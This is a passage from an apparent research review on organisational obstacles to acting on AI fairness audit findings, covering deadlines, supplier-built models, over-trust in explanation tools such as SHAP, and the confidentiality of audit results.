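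Deadlines are a common reason why audit findings don't lead to changes. The product team usually sets the timetable, and staff who test for fairness may have time for only a superficial check. Managers often resist fixes that would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups find it hardest to make time. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports similar problems from 26 interviews across 23 countries, with teams often putting accuracy, delivery dates and unfinished features ahead of fairness.

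Some staff get around this by adding fairness checks to a process the company already requires. Deng (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, reports on interviews and workshops with 23 people from 17 companies, who used privacy reviews in this way. They worried that this weakened the checks. A privacy review covers what data a system holds and who can see them, so a model that treats groups very differently may still pass.

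Auditors often can't order fixes for the problems they find. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems with several connected parts, managers took part in only 10.3% of the audits. An audit team that reports to engineers may persuade them to retrain a model, but postponing a launch or paying for new data usually requires a manager.

When a firm buys a model from a supplier, the people who find a problem are even further removed from those who can fix it. A hospital that discovers a bias in a purchased risk score can change its own cut-off, complain or cancel the contract, but it can't retrain the model. The supplier can, but it may never see the patient records that revealed the problem. In the same review, suppliers helped with the audit in about a quarter of the documents. US fair lending law doesn't solve this, since it covers lenders but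 not companies that only sell credit scores.

A contract could require the supplier to hand over test results, fix faults by a deadline and allow a retest. There seems to be little research on how many contracts include these terms.

Most of the evidence in this area comes from interviews. Two thirds of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used them, and only two ran controlled experiments. Staff who volunteer to talk about fairness may be more frustrated or more committed than their colleagues. Their accounts are good evidence of the obstacles they meet, but not of what share of audit findings leads to a changed model.

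### Explanations as a debugging tool

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations. They found that most of the explanation methods in use served engineers debugging a model, not the people affected by its decisions.

An engineer can use an explanation even if it is only roughly right. Suppose a model that predicts hospital readmissions gives a lot of weight to the patient's record number. An engineer who sees this in a SHAP chart will suspect a mistake, perhaps because the hospital gave its sickest patients numbers from a separate series. They can remove the input, retrain the model and see whether its predictions for new patients improve. If the explanation was misleading, the retest will expose that and the engineer will have wasted some time, whereas a rejected borrower has no such way to check a misleading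 explanation.

Newer studies describe wider and more formal use of explanation methods. According to Deng and colleagues, companies now set requirements for explainability because of regulation, customer demand and their own policies. Engineers used to run SHAP and LIME without modification, but many now adapt the output to show the features that matter to a particular audience. In health care and finance, some companies assign staff to design explanations with doctors or other experts.

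Practitioners' skill in interpreting model explanations has not kept pace with their use of them. Deng and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour in a model. Studies from 2023 to 2025 found the same habit. In the readmissions example, an over-trusting engineer might decide that record numbers reflect how long someone has been a patient and keep them as an input.

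Mistakes are particularly likely in work on fairness. In one study, some participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, which leaves in other columns that act as proxies for it. Others ran every fairness measure in a software package without knowing what the measures meant, then picked some to defend the model. An engineer can do the same with explanations by trying several methods and keeping the most reassuring chart. Technical staff also struggle to explain SHAP results to the managers who have to approve a fix.

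### Private findings

Companies have some good reasons to keep audit findings private. Employees may speak more freely, and the company can fix a fault before anyone exploits it. A firm with no legal duty to test for discrimination might also test more if it could keep the results to itself. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing could increase such a firm's legal risk, presumably because a plaintiff could use the results.

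Secrecy makes it easy for a firm to ignore an audit's findings, because it faces no public pressure to act on them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, written by professional auditors, says that most auditors publish neither their results nor their methods, often because the client insists on confidentiality.

The *Gender Shades* researchers kept their findings private for a limited time, much as computer security researchers do with newly discovered flaws. On December 19, 2017, they sent each company the paper with all company names removed. The New York Times reported the results, with names, on February 9, 2018. The companies had about seven weeks to prepare a response, but they could not stop publication.

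Findings can have an effect without being public, as bank examinations show. Examiners keep their conclusions confidential, but lenders take them very seriously because an examiner can follow up and start enforcement proceedings. A company with no such regulator faces neither threat when it receives a confidential report.

Outsiders cannot count the audit findings that companies have privately fixed or dropped. A company that wants credit for its fixes could publish each finding's date, repair deadline and retest result without revealing details of the model.
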